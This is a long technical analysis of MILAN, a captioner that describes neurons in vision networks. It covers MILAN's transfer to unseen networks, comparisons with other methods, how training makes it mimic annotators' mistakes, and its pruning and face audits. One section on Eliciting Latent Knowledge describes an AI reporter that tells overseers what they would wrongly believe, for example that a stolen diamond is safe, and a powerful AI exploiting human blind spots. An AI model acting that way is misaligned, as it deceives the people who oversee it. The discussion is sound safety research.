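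"Sea life" produces a vague phrase rather than a wrong one, possibly because the captioner scores whole phrases, so closely related phrases compete with each other. Suppose it gives ten phrases about different sea creatures a probability of 3% each, and "similar color patterns" 5%. The sea creature phrases have a total probability of 30%, but the vague phrase is still the most probable single phrase. Reranking would reverse the order only if annotators used the vague phrase at least 13 times as often as the best of the specific ones.

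Vague labels can also have causes other than missing training descriptions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports that Describe-and-Dissect, which doesn't train on annotators' descriptions, labelled one neuron "patterned items". The researchers say the method defaults to generic labels when a neuron has no clear meaning or several unrelated ones.

The cupcakes are probably missing because each extra word lowers $p(d \mid E)$. Reranking compensates for only part of this loss. If "dog faces and cupcakes" is 100,000 times less probable than "dog faces" under the prior, the longer phrase ranks higher only if the captioner assigns it at least a tenth of the shorter one's probability.

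This fault seems to be common. Hernandez and colleagues show 18 randomly chosen neurons from their transfer experiments, each with one human description. Six of these descriptions clearly list more than one kind of thing, and for five of the six MILAN's phrase drops or replaces at least one item:

| A person's description | MILAN's description |
|---|---|
| "heads and balloons" | "faces of things" |
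| "fruit, insects, food" | "food" |
| "green animals and plants" | "grass" |
| "windows and screens" | "signs and screens" |
| "sign or monument, keyboard" | "sewer cover, text on a sign", with the last part repeated |
| "red-orange text and objects" | "red colored object with text" |

Most of the missing items are ordinary, so a lack of training examples is unlikely to explain all of these errors. MILAN can also include two unrelated things in one description, such as animals and vehicles for one neuron in ResNet18.

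### Leaving ImageNet out of the training data

A better test would remove a known concept from the training data and then look for errors on it. Oikarinen and Weng came closest to this when they applied two versions of MILAN to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One version was trained on descriptions of neurons from both ImageNet and Places365 networks, and the other only on descriptions from Places365 networks. Places365 consists of scenes, so its networks probably have few neurons that detect small animals, and annotators would have had little reason to mention them.

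The Places-only version struggled more with concepts such as spiders, which Oikarinen and Weng take as a sign of poor generalization. They also tested the reverse, applying an ImageNet-only version to a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. It did about as well as the version trained on both but was wrong or too generic for more neurons. For example, it described a neuron for buses as "vehicles".

In an early layer of ResNet-50, the versions gave very similar descriptions. The version trained on both datasets produced "green areas in picture", "horizontal stripes" and "purple and red objects", and for the same neurons the Places-only version produced "green objects", "stripes" and "pink and purple objects". Colours and stripes are common in both datasets, while spiders are mostly in one. We would expect this similarity in the early layer if the Places-only version's errors came from missing descriptions.

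But the comparison is only qualitative. Oikarinen and Weng coloured each description green, yellow or red by their own judgement of how well it matched five images, and they don't report totals for the two versions. They were also introducing a competing method, and the spider and bus examples come from neurons selected as especially interpretable. The paper's code, *CLIP dissect*, includes ResNet-50 labels from both versions, so someone could measure the difference without training anything.

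The original BERTScore for transfer from Places365 to ImageNet averages over all kinds of neurons, so it can't show whether the errors are concentrated on concepts missing from the annotations.

### Neurons whose correct name is known

Oikarinen and Weng scored descriptions of ResNet-50's 1,000 output neurons by comparing them with the class names, which are the correct answers, once with CLIP's text encoder and once with mpnet. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* repeats the test for Describe-and-Dissect:

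| Method | List of possible labels | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden's labels | .693 | .295 |
| MILAN | none | .708 | .279 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | none | .760 | .459 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden's labels | .739 | .420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common English words | .790 | .526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | the ImageNet class names | .990 | .975 |

The last row shows how much a list can help. When CLIP-Dissect's list consists of the 1,000 class names, the test becomes multiple choice, and the method picks exactly the right name for 95% of the neurons. A list of 20,000 single words gives a smaller advantage. It can include one-word class names such as "zebra" but not longer ones such as "sea lion".

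The later paper compares Describe-and-Dissect only with MILAN because both generate their own descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect does clearly better on both measures. The paper also reports BERTScores of .829 for Describe-and-Dissect and .821 for MILAN, but these are raw scores close to the baseline for random sentences, so they add little evidence.

Scoring MILAN's descriptions of output neurons by their similarity to class names puts it at a disadvantage in other ways. Class names are nouns for objects, while MILAN's annotators described the contents of highlighted regions, often by colour, texture or position. "Brown fur" might fairly describe the top images for a dog breed, but it isn't much like the breed's name. An output neuron also produces one number for the whole image, so unlike the neurons in MILANNOTATIONS, it has no activation map from which to make a mask. The test neurons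 therefore differ in kind from those in MILAN's training data, even when the images show familiar objects.

Describing every neuron with the word "depictions" beat every method when the reference was the annotators' descriptions, but neither paper reports how a fixed word would score here. Without that control, we can't tell whether a CLIP similarity of .708 means that MILAN's descriptions are roughly right or unrelated to the class.

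These disadvantages don't seem to explain all of MILAN's deficit. Oikarinen and Weng also ran CLIP-Dissect with images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures with no dogs or birds, although ImageNet has many classes of both. With the 20,000-word list, CLIP-Dissect still scored .730 and .366, higher than MILAN did with ImageNet images.

Oikarinen and Weng also devised a test for hidden neurons, which do have activation maps. They took ResNet-50's last hidden layer and, for each image $x$ that the network assigned to class $c$, found the neuron that contributed most to this decision:

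$$k = \arg\max_j \; W_{c,j}\, g(A_j(x))$$

Here $A_j(x)$ is neuron $j$'s activation map, $g$ averages it, and $W_{c,j}$ is the weight from that neuron to class $c$. They then guessed the image's class by choosing the class name most similar to the neuron's description. The guess was right for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's.

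MILAN comes last, but its descriptions carry some information about the classes, since random guesses among 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time. Even perfect descriptions would score far below 100%. If a neuron for wheels contributes most to the class "school bus", then "wheels" is the correct description but will probably lead to the wrong guess. This lowers every method's score, although it may affect accurate descriptions of parts and textures more than names of objects.

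### Finding a neuron for a new class

Another test in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* starts from a class and looks for a neuron. The researchers used MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect to label every neuron in the last residual stage of an ImageNet ResNet-50. They then took classes from three other datasets and, for each one, found the neuron whose description was closest to the class name. Finally, they used that neuron's average activation as a detector for the class and measured its AUC:

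| Source of the classes | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | .591 | .704 |
| CIFAR-100 | .651 | .740 |
| Places365 | .650 | .709 |

This avoids one weakness of the output-layer test, because the final score depends on the neuron's behaviour rather than on wording. A description can be worded very differently from the class name and still do well, if it is closer to that name than the other neurons' descriptions are and the neuron responds to the class.

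MILAN does better here than its near-chance results in CoSy might suggest, but it trails Describe-and-Dissect on all three datasets. The researchers suspect that its descriptions are too generic to pick out a suitable neuron. If several neurons share the closest description, the test averages their AUCs. When MILAN gives many neurons the same phrase and only one of them detects the class well, the others lower the score.

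The researchers chose datasets outside ResNet-50's training data, so the classes are at least partly new to it. They aren't necessarily new to MILAN, since about half of its training descriptions come from Places365 networks. The gap between the methods is also smallest on Places365, at .059, compared with .089 on CIFAR-100 and .113 on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with MILAN doing better on subjects its annotators described, but three results can't establish that because the datasets differ in many other ways.

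### Medical scans, satellite images and other specialised material

No published study seems to have measured how well MILAN describes networks trained on medical scans, satellite images or other specialised material. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the captioner may behave in unexpected ways far outside its training domain, but all their transfer tests use networks trained on everyday photographs.

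Judging by its failures on photographs, MILAN would probably describe a neuron that responds to collapsed lungs in chest X-rays as "white areas" or as a familiar object with a similar shape. This is a guess, but MILAN couldn't output the medical term unless some annotator had used it. Collecting the missing descriptions would be harder than it was for MILANNOTATIONS, because a radiologist would have to identify what 15 X-rays have in common.

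CLIP-Dissect does not need new descriptions, because a user can add medical terms to its list. However, CLIP must still be able to match those terms to images. Oikarinen and Weng expect that CLIP-Dissect may not work without changes on highly specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images.

The closest evidence comes from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which applies Describe-and-Dissect, but not MILAN, to two networks that classify land in images taken from above. One of them, Tile2Vec, learned from aerial photographs of the United States. For Tile2Vec, the researchers changed the prompt to ask for labels related to landscapes and satellite imagery, so even a method built from general-purpose models needed some adaptation.

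They then removed Tile2Vec neurons whose descriptions didn't resemble any other neuron's, treating these as uninterpretable, and retrained the classifier that uses the network's output. Depending on the layer, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points higher than after removing neurons at random. The descriptions therefore contain some information about which neurons matter, but they aren't necessarily correct, since they could group similar neurons together and still give every group the wrong name.

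The second network is a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten types of land cover. Describe-and-Dissect labelled 41.65% of the neurons in its last stage "fishing". Removing all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any of the ten classes. The researchers had searched for the images that most activated each neuron in a pool that combined EuroSAT with ImageNet and Broden, so these neurons may respond to photographs of fishing and be inactive on satellite images. If so, "fishing" describes the photographs but not anything the network does when it classifies land cover.

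Another 29.74% of the neurons had labels related to "pink" or "purple", and removing these neurons cut average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%. The paper concludes that the network relies on colours that have nothing to do with land cover. But the neurons could instead be detecting something useful in satellite images, such as a type of vegetation, that "pink" describes poorly. The removal experiment shows that the neurons are important, but it can't show which explanation is right, and nobody compared the labels with descriptions from people who know satellite imagery.

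## Has the captioner learned what neurons detect, or how annotators write?

MILAN's captioner has learned to predict what an annotator would write about 15 masked images. When annotators describe a neuron correctly, an accurate prediction of their words is also a correct description of the neuron. But when they share a mistake or leave something out, training favours captions that do the same.

### Why training rewards shared mistakes

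*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* defines $p(d \mid E)$ by what a human would write, not by what the neuron responds to, and the training loss follows that definition. Let $q(d \mid E)$ be the distribution of descriptions that annotators would actually write for an exemplar set. The captioner's average loss on that set is

$$-\sum_d q(d \mid E) \log p(d \mid E) = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

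$H(q)$ measures how much the annotators' descriptions vary, which the captioner can't change. The second term measures how far the captioner's distribution is from theirs, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A captioner therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if it makes the annotators' mistakes as often as they do.

One ResNet152 neuron probably detects blue, but annotators associated it with underwater scenes. If 60% of annotators wrote "underwater" for its exemplars and 40% wrote "blue areas", a captioner that assigned these same probabilities would have an average loss of 0.67. One that gave "blue areas", the better description, 90% and "underwater" 10% would have a loss of 1.42, so training would move it towards the annotators' mistake.

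This argument applies to the best possible captioner with unlimited data. MILAN has to generalise from one neuron to another, which tends to average out the mistakes of individual annotators, but not mistakes that many annotators make about the same kind of image.

### What MILAN's phrases look like

Hernandez and colleagues compare the annotators' descriptions with those that MILAN produced for held-out neurons in its thirteen generalization experiments:

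| | Annotators | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| Words per description | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Distinct words | 4,597 | 1,002 |
| Nouns | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Adjectives | 9.4% | 19.8% |
| Prepositions | 10.9% | 11.1% |

MILAN's vocabulary is small, even accounting for its shorter phrases. Its 51,585 descriptions contain only 1,002 distinct words, while the annotators used 1,970 in about 6,100 descriptions of a single stage of ResNet152.

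The doubling in adjectives' share of words overstates how many more adjectives MILAN uses, because its descriptions are also shorter, with far fewer nouns. An average human description contains 0.42 adjectives and 2.2 nouns, and an average MILAN description contains 0.53 adjectives and 1.4 nouns. If MILAN had used adjectives at the human rate of 0.42 per description, its shorter phrases would still have raised their share to 16%.

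If the captioner simply copied its training text, its share of adjectives should match the descriptions it trained on. If it described new neurons as annotators do, the share should match the human descriptions of those neurons. The table below compares both with MILAN's share, using averages calculated from the paper's figures for each layer:

| Trained on | Tested on | Annotators, training neurons | Annotators, test neurons | MILAN, test neurons |
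|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 19% | 8% | 21% |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Convolutional | DINO | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 9% | 11% | 27% |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 11% | 8% | 25% |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 8% | 11% | 14% |

MILAN's share is higher than both human figures in every row. The captioner trained on ResNet152 saw few adjectives in training but used many for AlexNet, as annotators did, so it does respond to the images to some extent. But in the two BigGAN rows, MILAN used more adjectives for the network that annotators described with fewer.

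MILAN's excess of adjectives is also larger on unfamiliar networks. In the six within-network experiments, it averages 3.3 words per phrase and 13% adjectives. In the seven transfer experiments, it averages 2.7 words and 20%, although the annotators' descriptions have about 4.5 words and 10% adjectives in both cases. The captioner may be naming colours when it can't identify the object, but these figures can't confirm that.

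### Habits that the search exaggerates or removes

Even a model that imitated the annotators perfectly wouldn't write like them if it used MILAN's search. An annotator's description is like a random draw from $q(d \mid E)$, whereas beam search looks for the most probable phrases. If "red objects" is the most common description of a certain kind of neuron, even at only 5%, the search will favour it for every neuron of that kind, and the longer phrases will disappear.

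Short phrases and a small vocabulary are therefore poor evidence that the captioner failed to learn how annotators write. Reranking with the description prior partly counteracts the search because it favours rare phrases, which tend to be longer. The captioner's most probable phrases are likely even shorter than 2.7 words on average, but Hernandez and colleagues report these statistics only for the full procedure.

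A researcher could separate the captioner's effect from the search's by drawing phrases at random from $p(d \mid E)$, without beam search or reranking, and counting their words and adjectives. If the samples had about 4.5 words and 10% adjectives, the captioner would have learned the annotators' style, and the search would cause most of the difference.

### How the instructions shape the descriptions

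The instruction to summarize everything encouraged lists, but some annotators looked for a shared property instead. For one ResNet152 neuron, the three descriptions are "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". For an AlexNet neuron, one annotator wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers" and another "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The descriptions of shape are probably closer to what these neurons detect, but the training loss treats every description as equally correct.

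Lists then score poorly in the search because different versions of the same list compete with each other, as phrases about sea life may do. The annotators described another ResNet152 neuron as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts", and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". A short phrase like "plaid shirts" can easily score higher than any of these, which may be another reason MILAN drops items that annotators listed.

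The instructions also didn't ask annotators how sure they were, so a guess and a confident identification look the same in the training data.

Different instructions to annotators might have produced a different captioner. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies what people leave out when they caption ordinary images. Vision-language models trained on such captions reason poorly about the missing kinds of information. The paper also finds that annotators' instructions affect how much of this information they include. Nobody seems to have tested whether instructions have a similar effect on descriptions of neurons, for example by asking annotators for "the one property that all the regions share".

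### What subtracting the description prior can fix

The description prior only partly removes a general habit. Suppose that annotators use a phrase $b(d)$ times as often as they should, whatever the neuron. This factor raises both $p(d \mid E)$ and $p(d)$, so subtracting a fraction $\lambda$ of the prior leaves

$$\log b(d) - \lambda \log b(d) = (1-\lambda)\log b(d)$$

At MILAN's setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, a phrase that annotators' habits make 100 times too common is still $100^{0.8}$, or about 40, times too common after the correction. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would remove the effect of these habits completely but would also favour garbled text. The correction penalises lazy phrases and also phrases that are common because many neurons really do detect the same thing.

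A mistake that depends on the images is different. Annotators who write "underwater" for blue patches don't write it for dogs or wheels, so the mistake raises $p(d \mid E)$ a lot for blue neurons and $p(d)$ only slightly. Suppose that "underwater" makes up 0.7% of descriptions across all neurons and "blue areas" 1%. For a blue neuron, the captioner gives them 60% and 40%, as before:

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Weighted score, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Full PMI, $\lambda = 1$ |
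|---|---|---|---|---|
| "underwater" | .60 | .007 | **0.48** | **4.45** |
| "blue areas" | .40 | .010 | 0.00 | 3.69 |

"Underwater" scores higher than "blue areas" at both settings, and reranking slightly increases its lead. PMI gives higher scores to phrases that the exemplars make unusually probable, including a mistake that annotators make only for one kind of image. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the correct phrase, "blue areas", would score higher only if annotators used "underwater" at least 7.6 times as often across all neurons, and then only because "blue areas" was rarer.

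### Earlier evidence that models learn their annotators

Researchers had found similar problems in other models long before MILAN. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared MSCOCO captions with complete labels for 73 kinds of object and found that people mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. People also leave out typical properties, so they call a scooter yellow but rarely say so of bananas. If a neuron detected yellow and its top images were mostly bananas, annotators might just write "bananas".

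Misra and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on such labels learns to mimic the omissions. Their solution separates whether a concept is present from whether a person would mention it:

$$h(y \mid I) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} r(y \mid z, I)\, v(z \mid I)$$

Here $v$ is the probability that the concept is in image $I$ ($z=1$) or absent ($z=0$), $r$ is the probability that a person mentions it ($y=1$) or doesn't, and $h$ is the resulting prediction of the human label. The model learns $v$ and $r$ from human labels alone. Scored against people's captions, one version's prediction of human labels had a mean average precision of 36.3, against 35.1 for its prediction of what was present. The gap is small, but it shows that scoring against human text can favour the output that reproduces human omissions. BERTScore against MILANNOTATIONS has the same weakness.

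MILAN has no equivalent of $v$, and its description prior is not a substitute for $r$ because, unlike $r$, it does not depend on the image.

Captioners also mention things that aren't there. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often captions named one of 80 kinds of object that wasn't in the image. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions did. (Researchers still use their measure, called CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to vision-language models.)

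To find out why captioners invent objects, one study compared each captioner's errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one using only the image and the other only the preceding words. The captioners that invented more objects tended to make errors that the word-only model would also make. For example, one captioner added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli, because "fork" is a likely word in a sentence about a plate of food.

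Att2In, one of the models tested, is similar to the model that MILAN's decoder comes from. On the standard test, 10.8% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and this rose to 14.1% when the test images contained new combinations of objects. The increase is relevant to transfer because new networks also give MILAN new combinations. But Att2In describes single photographs, so we can't use its error rates to estimate how often MILAN makes the same mistake.

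The study also shows that captions can match human text more closely while becoming less accurate. Rohrbach and colleagues trained five captioners a second way, to maximise CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions. CIDEr rose for all five, but the share of captions with an invented object also rose for three of them, in the worst case from 8.4% to 13.6%. MILAN doesn't train on such a metric directly, although it uses BLEU to decide when to stop. Its beam search may also help limit invented objects, as a wider beam reduced them in the captioners with ordinary training.

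### The same annotators on both sides of the test

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied individual annotators rather than shared habits, using three language datasets in which crowd workers had written questions or sentences. Giving a language model the ID of the worker who wrote each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, although the last gain could be chance. A model could also often recognise the most prolific workers from their writing alone.

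They then tested the model on workers whose examples weren't in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split for all five groups of less prolific workers. The results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether the unseen workers had written harder examples, they moved some of the examples by each of the most prolific workers into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI, which has far more examples. They recommend that training and test sets have different annotators.

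Hernandez and colleagues' splits all separate neurons or networks, not annotators, so the same workers may have written both the training and test descriptions. A transfer score therefore measures how well MILAN predicts descriptions of neurons in new networks by annotators whose writing it may already have seen in training.

The effect may be weaker for MILAN, because its captioner receives only images, whereas the models that Geva and colleagues tested received the workers' own text and could pick up their style from it. MILAN's captioner could still learn workers' styles if a few people described most of one network's neurons. If that happened with BigGAN, for example, a captioner trained on BigGAN could learn to use those people's favourite words for BigGAN's kind of image. Some of MILAN's loss of accuracy on new networks would then come from a change of writers. Training on some workers'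 descriptions and testing on other workers' could check this, if records of who wrote each description still exist.

More recent research tries to model such differences instead of averaging over them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes models with a shared encoder and a separate predictor $p^{(j)}(y \mid x)$ for each annotator $j$. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) extends the idea to the explanations that people write for their labels. It finds that a model can learn how each person chooses and explains labels, but tests this on only two datasets of sentence pairs, each with four annotators and hundreds of examples per annotator.

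A neuron captioner with a separate predictor for each annotator could identify one annotator's tendency to write lists or use the word "merchandise", but not a mistake that all the annotators made, because there would be no disagreement to learn from.

### The human simulator problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of this problem in AI safety research. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture could look fine after the diamond has gone. The AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, because the AI had to work out what would happen to predict the picture. The aim is to train a "reporter", a model that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the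 diamond still in the room?"

The obvious training data are questions that people have answered after watching the video. Two different reporters would do well on them. A *direct translator* converts the AI's internal information into human terms and gives the true answer. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people are right, so training data without mistakes can't separate them. If the data contain mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies them. It would then report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person that it is.

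MILAN's captioner is a human simulator by design. It is trained to produce the annotators' descriptions from the same evidence they had, the masked images. It can't become a direct translator, because it never receives the target network's weights or its activations on other images. A reporter could become either, and the worry is that training might produce the simulator instead of the translator.

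In other ways, MILAN's situation is much less worrying. Christiano and colleagues worry about a powerful AI that searches for plans that look good to people and could therefore exploit their blind spots. Nothing selects MILAN's exemplars to mislead annotators. People can also check a neuron's description by running new images through the network, while the imagined guards have no independent way to check the diamond. And a simulator of careful, well-informed annotators would be useful.

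Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from someone who knows the truth. A person who operates the vault and tampers with the camera can say what really happened, even if observers are fooled. For neurons, a researcher could build detectors with known functions and use the correct descriptions as training data. Training would then penalize the captioner for repeating annotators' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue that this isn't enough in their worst case, because a reporter could learn to simulate a more thorough observer and still miss what no human understands. But simulating a more thorough observer is probably enough to describe a detector of blue correctly.

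Rewarding more varied answers is less promising. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers that fit what a person would see, so its answers would vary without being more truthful. A captioner rewarded for using more than MILAN's 1,002 words could similarly choose among different phrases that all fit the 15 images.

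### An experiment to separate the two

For most neurons, MILAN would produce the same description whether it had learned what neurons detect or only how annotators describe them. Distinguishing the two requires neurons that annotators consistently describe incorrectly, even though the 15 exemplars contain enough evidence for a correct description.

To find them, a researcher could take neurons from a network outside MILANNOTATIONS and ask 30 new workers to describe each one under the original instructions. At 8 cents per description, 50 neurons would cost $120. The researcher would then test the most popular description of each neuron on new images. If it was "underwater", the test would include blue walls, blue cars, and brown or green underwater scenes. A neuron that responded to the walls and cars but not to the brown or green water would be detecting blue. A few experts would then study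 the same 15 exemplars without a time limit. If they couldn't find the right description either, the neuron would be unsuitable, because the captioner couldn't fairly be expected to find it.

For each remaining neuron, the researcher would sample 100 phrases from the captioner and sort them into correct descriptions, the workers' usual mistake, and everything else. If the captioner imitates annotators, the proportions should be close to the workers' own, so if 60% of workers wrote "underwater" or something similar, about 60% of the samples should match. If it has learned to recognise what neurons detect despite its annotators' mistakes, correct descriptions should be consistently more common in its samples than in the workers' answers. This could happen if the captioner learned from other neurons that regions like these are "blue". The researcher would then apply MILAN's reranking to the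 samples to see whether it makes the shared mistakes more or less common.

A cheaper experiment would be to plant mistakes in the training data and retrain the captioner. A researcher could replace half of the descriptions of blue neurons with "underwater" and add "picture of" to half of all descriptions, regardless of the neuron. If the imitation argument is right, both changes will appear in about half of the relevant sampled captions. Reranking should then reduce "picture of" but have little effect on "underwater". This would test how MILAN handles the two kinds of error, but only the experiment with new workers could show how often it repeats real annotators' mistakes.

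## Can the captions be acted on in networks the captioner never saw?

Researchers can act on captions in networks the captioner never saw, at least when they need only a word or two from each caption. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's captions to identify the kinds of neurons a classifier relies on, to search networks for face detectors, and to make a classifier harder to mislead with text. None of the networks in these experiments supplied neurons to MILANNOTATIONS, so each experiment also tests transfer. The results depend on how the networks behave, not only on how closely the captions resemble annotators' phrases.

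The new networks are fairly similar to the ones the captioner was trained on, though. They all classify original or altered ImageNet photographs, and two of the three experiments use ResNet18, a smaller version of the ResNet152 in the training data.

### Removing neurons according to their captions

For the first experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on all the convolutional seed networks and used it to caption the neurons of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They gave each caption seven scores. Four count its nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. The other three measure its length, how deeply its grammar is nested, and the largest distance between the word vectors of any two words, which is high for a caption that mentions both animals and vehicles.

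For each score, they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, 2% at a time, and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet's validation images after every step. They also removed neurons in five random orders. When they started with neurons whose captions had many adjectives or prepositions, accuracy fell much faster than in the random orders. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose captions contained very dissimilar words. They conclude that neurons for attributes and spatial relations matter more to the classifier, and neurons that respond to unrelated things matter less.

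Differences between layers could explain much of this. The captioned layers of ResNet18 have 64, 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons. One step removes about 20 neurons, which is 31% of the first layer but only 4% of the last. A random order takes half of its neurons from the last layer. Adjectives are most common in captions for early layers, and dissimilar words in captions for late ones, so we'd expect both results if only the layer mattered. Prepositions are most common in the middle layers, which are also narrower than the last. A better control would remove random neurons from the same layers in the same proportions, but the paper doesn't report one.

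Ties in adjective count could make the problem worse. MILAN's captions are so short that most contain one adjective or none, and the paper doesn't explain how tied neurons were ordered. If they stayed in network order, those in the early layers came first.

It's also unclear whether a caption with many adjectives means the neuron detects an attribute. MILAN uses more adjectives on unfamiliar networks than annotators do, and one of the first neurons removed for its adjectives had a garbled caption. The experiment gives some evidence that a caption's wording is related to the neuron's importance, but not that the captions are correct.

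A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing what a caption means. MILAN described one neuron as responding to animals and vehicles, and the neuron's outgoing weights strongly affect the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier changed its prediction to "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" class is for amphibious vehicles, not frogs, so the prediction is close to correct for the pasted object, although Hernandez and colleagues present it as a vehicle triggering an animal class. This example doesn't test the animal half of the caption.

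### Face detectors in networks trained on blurred faces

The second experiment is an audit of networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, made this version to protect the privacy of the people pictured. They ran an automatic face detector on 1.43 million images and had crowd workers correct the results, finding 562,626 faces in 17% of the images. Blurring these faces lowered classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

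Hernandez and colleagues captioned neurons in 12 classifiers trained on the blurred images and the same neurons in 12 ordinary counterparts. For every neuron whose caption contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", they inspected the exemplars, which were all unblurred. They counted 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142, one third fewer, in the networks trained on blurred images.

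People had to check the captions because the keywords also match ones like "dog noses". The simplest conclusion is that networks trained on blurred faces still have neurons that respond to unblurred ones. After the check, this is fairly secure, since it requires only some of the captions to be correct.

The size of the reduction is less certain, because nobody counted the face neurons that MILAN's captions overlooked. If a network has $N$ face neurons and the captions reveal a fraction $r$ of them, the audit counts $rN$. The ratio between the two groups of networks is then

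$$\frac{N_{\text{blurred}}}{N_{\text{ordinary}}} = \frac{142}{213} \times \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{r_{\text{blurred}}}$$

If the captions identify 80% of face neurons in the ordinary networks but only 60% in the blurred group, the true reduction is 11% instead of 33%. This could happen if face neurons in the blurred group respond to a wider mixture of things and get captions like "animals". Researchers could estimate $r$ for each group by inspecting a random sample of neurons without the keywords.

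The audit also doesn't show where the remaining face neurons came from. Animal faces mostly stayed sharp, and a neuron that learned from dogs might respond to people. A blurred face also keeps some of its shape and colour. Some human faces were never blurred. Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 images from 20 categories where they expected the face detector to do badly, and found 19 faces that were still unmarked after crowd workers' corrections. At that rate, about 27,000 faces would have stayed sharp in the whole collection, although the true number should be lower because these categories were unusually difficult.

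Hernandez and colleagues report that several of the neurons seemed to prefer women's faces or Asian faces. In the abstract of his thesis, also titled *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez says the audit found neurons "sensitive to protected categories like race and gender". The conference paper's abstract mentions only human faces, which fits the evidence better. The keywords don't distinguish groups of people, so the finding relies on people looking at the exemplars. A small set of exemplars could look one-sided because of which people appear in ImageNet. Measuring each neuron's response to a balanced set of faces would settle whether it has such a preference.

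### Deleting neurons that respond to text

In the third experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a new ResNet18 on 10 ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, writing the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of the images. They then tested it on 1,000 images whose corners showed a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text.

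MILAN's captions for 300 of the network's 1,024 examined neurons contained "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues removed each of these neurons on its own to measure its effect on validation accuracy, put it back, and then deleted them cumulatively, starting with the least important. The accuracies after deletion in this table come from adding the reported gains to 58.8%:

| Neurons deleted | Accuracy with random class names |
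|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 8 text neurons, number chosen without misleading images | 61.9% |
| 13 text neurons, number chosen with misleading images | 63.7% |
| Neurons of any kind, least important first | below 59.8% |

The larger gain of 4.9 points closes 44% of the gap to 69.9%, but it relies on the test images to decide when to stop, and someone repairing a real classifier wouldn't usually have those images. The gain of 3.1 points is more realistic because it uses validation images like those in the training set to decide when to stop. It amounts to 31 more correct answers out of 1,000 and was measured on a single trained network.

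The order of deletion may have kept the gain small. Half of the validation images carry the correct class name, so a neuron that helps the network use the name improves validation accuracy. The procedure ranks such a neuron as important and deletes it late, even though it may do the most harm when the name is wrong.

The control in the last row makes it unlikely that the sorting alone produced the gain. A more convincing control would be to pick 300 neurons at random from the same layers, sort them the same way, and repeat this many times.

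We also don't know how many of the 300 neurons detect text, since the paper doesn't report checking them by hand as it does for faces. It would help to count the captions with these keywords in a ResNet18 trained on the same photographs without the class names. Here too, the paper doesn't report how many neurons the captions overlooked. Inspecting 100 of the other 724 neurons would give a rough estimate. If 10 of them detected text, the captions would have overlooked about 72 in total.

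### Why a keyword can work when the sentence is wrong

These results are more encouraging than MILAN's low scores in CoSy, but CoSy requires more precise captions. It generates images from the whole caption, so a missing detail or a vague phrase can lower the score. A search for "text" finds neurons captioned "text", "words and letters" or "red colored object with text" equally well, and a search for "vehicles" still finds a bus detector that MILAN captions "vehicles".

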